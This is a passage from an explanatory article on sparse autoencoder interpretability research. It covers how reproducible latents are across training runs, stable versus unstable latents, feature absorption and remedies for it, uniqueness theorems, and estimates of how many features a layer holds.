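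By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Agreement was lower when dictionaries had more latents or let more of them be active, and it rose with longer training. Some of the unshared latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to stray characters inside words.

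Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones did. Earlier work with smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that they shared more than 90 percent of their latents. Bricken and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, but they compared dictionaries for two separately trained models, which is a harder test. The median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

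Random directions in several hundred dimensions almost never come close to the threshold of 0.7, so a match is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the threshold allows two directions to lie 45 degrees apart. A latent for "blue square" made of equal parts "blue" and "square" would match each of them at 0.71. A "short" latent that has absorbed all of "starts with S" would likewise match both "short" and "starts with S". Two dictionaries can therefore match by this rule and still divide up the features differently.

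Two latents with matching directions do not always affect the network in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Unstable latents in a stable region

Comparing two runs can't show whether a latent usually recurs or did so by luck. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 percent. They also repeated the experiment with other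 designs.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The average TopK latent recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is more reassuring than Paulo and Belrose's figure, though the matching rule was also looser. More training did not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

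The L1 design's high agreement doesn't make it the most accurate. Absorption lowers the L1 loss in every run, so every run can learn the same absorbed latents. Repeating a run exposes only the errors that differ between runs.

Unstable latents had less effect on the model. Because they were active less often, the group removed four of them for every stable one, yet reconstruction and next-token prediction still changed much less than when it removed stable latents. The labels also differed in kind, with the word "substring" appearing in 39 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent for stable ones.

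Comparing repeated runs also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which automated labelling often can't do. The share of stable latents was much lower in a GPT-2 with random weights.

The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but the region they occupied did. Their directions spread over about 59 to 65 percent of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 percent for stable latents, and the main axes of this region in one run fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. The exact symmetries of a sparse autoencoder only reorder and rescale its latents, but within a group of latents that are active together, different sets of directions may work almost equally well. In GPT-2 small, however, 59 percent of the dimensions is about 450, so agreement on this region narrows down the latents' directions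 much less than agreement on a plane would.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries from different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. All 20 were real, so a latent's failure to recur doesn't prove that it matches no real feature. They add that unstable latents in a language model may not all arise this way. A curved feature that each run divides at different points could also produce latents that don't recur.

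### Repairs and what they cost

One remedy for instability is to combine dictionaries from several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. However, that training made some of its latents less reproducible, and the method needs several complete training runs.

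Matryoshka dictionaries are a remedy for absorption. The designer chooses several sizes, and the first latents up to each size must reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. Suppose the smallest of these nested dictionaries has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". On the word "short", the dictionary's squared error is 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption would add p₁₁ to this dictionary's loss but reduce an L1 penalty by at most λp₁₁, where λ is the penalty's weight. The general latent therefore stays mostly on unless λ is very high.

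The reported absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, with slightly worse reconstruction. But that rate only counts general latents that are completely silent, so a latent that became weakly active would also count as fixed. Nesting can also bring back hedging, because each inner dictionary is narrow. And less absorption doesn't guarantee that the latents are right, since Matryoshka dictionaries recovered features poorly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

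### When a dictionary has to be unique

Peng and colleagues instead ask what conditions would make one dictionary the right one. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, which they call atoms, with nonnegative weights. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out, and that every set of K atoms occurs together at sufficiently varied strengths.

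The paper proves that other exact dictionaries are less efficient under these conditions. No exact dictionary of any width can represent the vectors with fewer than K active latents each. A dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some vectors, and a dictionary with M latents and K active per vector must be the original with its latents reordered.

The colours and shapes example fails the last condition, because a shape is never both red and blue, so some pairs of atoms don't occur. The theorem therefore doesn't apply. Although M is 6 and K is 2, the dictionary of nine coloured shapes is also exact, and it needs only one active latent. Text has many such exclusions. Even without them, the condition would be hard to meet, since 1,000 atoms taken ten at a time form about 10²³ combinations. Trained dictionaries also leave a reconstruction error, so an exact sum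 is an idealisation.

The word "short" violates the condition too, because it never occurs without its first letter. Peng and colleagues cover such families with a separate theorem. It guarantees that latents are active at the right times, but not that they have particular directions. The theorem allows a specific feature to be stronger than the general one, which makes full absorption inexact. If "short" has the value 2 and "starts with S" has the value 1, a specific latent with δ = 1 would supply twice as much of the S direction as it should, and the general latent can't go negative to correct this. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature in their experiments, complete absorption also became partial.

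The most useful part of the theory concerns dictionaries that are too small. If training comes close enough to the lowest possible error with the right number of active latents, the most common atoms should appear first and stay as the dictionary grows. But the guarantee is weak, covering only on the order of √m atoms for a dictionary of m latents if the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i². For 131,072 latents, that is about 360 atoms, ignoring an unknown constant factor. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

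The group tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, while the share never exceeded 15 percent for principal component analysis. This supports the prediction that common latents persist, and it is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, whose most frequent latents also tended to recur. But persistence can't show that the latents are atoms, since a common mixture could persist too. Both models produce one vector for a whole text, and the group hasn't yet tested residual streams, which most of the dispute is about.

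### Counting the latents that recur

The overlap between two dictionaries can't be used to estimate the total number of features, because some latents recur in almost every run and others in almost none. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Applying this method to the two Pythia dictionaries would give 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features, but only by assuming that every latent is equally likely to recur. If every latent had a 42 percent chance of recurring in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, would still have no partner after eight further runs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries in all and found that about 35 percent of latents still had none.

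In the GPT-2 experiment, 52 percent of the 16,384 latents were stable. That is about 8,500, or eleven times the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. This count supports the case for more features than dimensions better than the total number of latents does, because chance can't explain it and the random network didn't reproduce it. But the count depends on the autoencoder's design, since the L1 design gives about 13,300 for the same layer. Stable latents can also be combinations of a smaller set of features, as in the coloured shapes example.

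The disagreement between runs isn't evidence for a small number of features either. Runs on the artificial data disagreed on a fifth of the features, even though that data had 100 features in only 32 dimensions. When a dictionary is too narrow for all of a layer's features, different runs could also include different rare ones. If the set of features is fixed, the number of stable latents should level off as dictionaries get wider, provided that enough latents are allowed to be active. Checking this for a residual stream would require many runs at each of several widths, and the widest dictionaries take the most compute to train.
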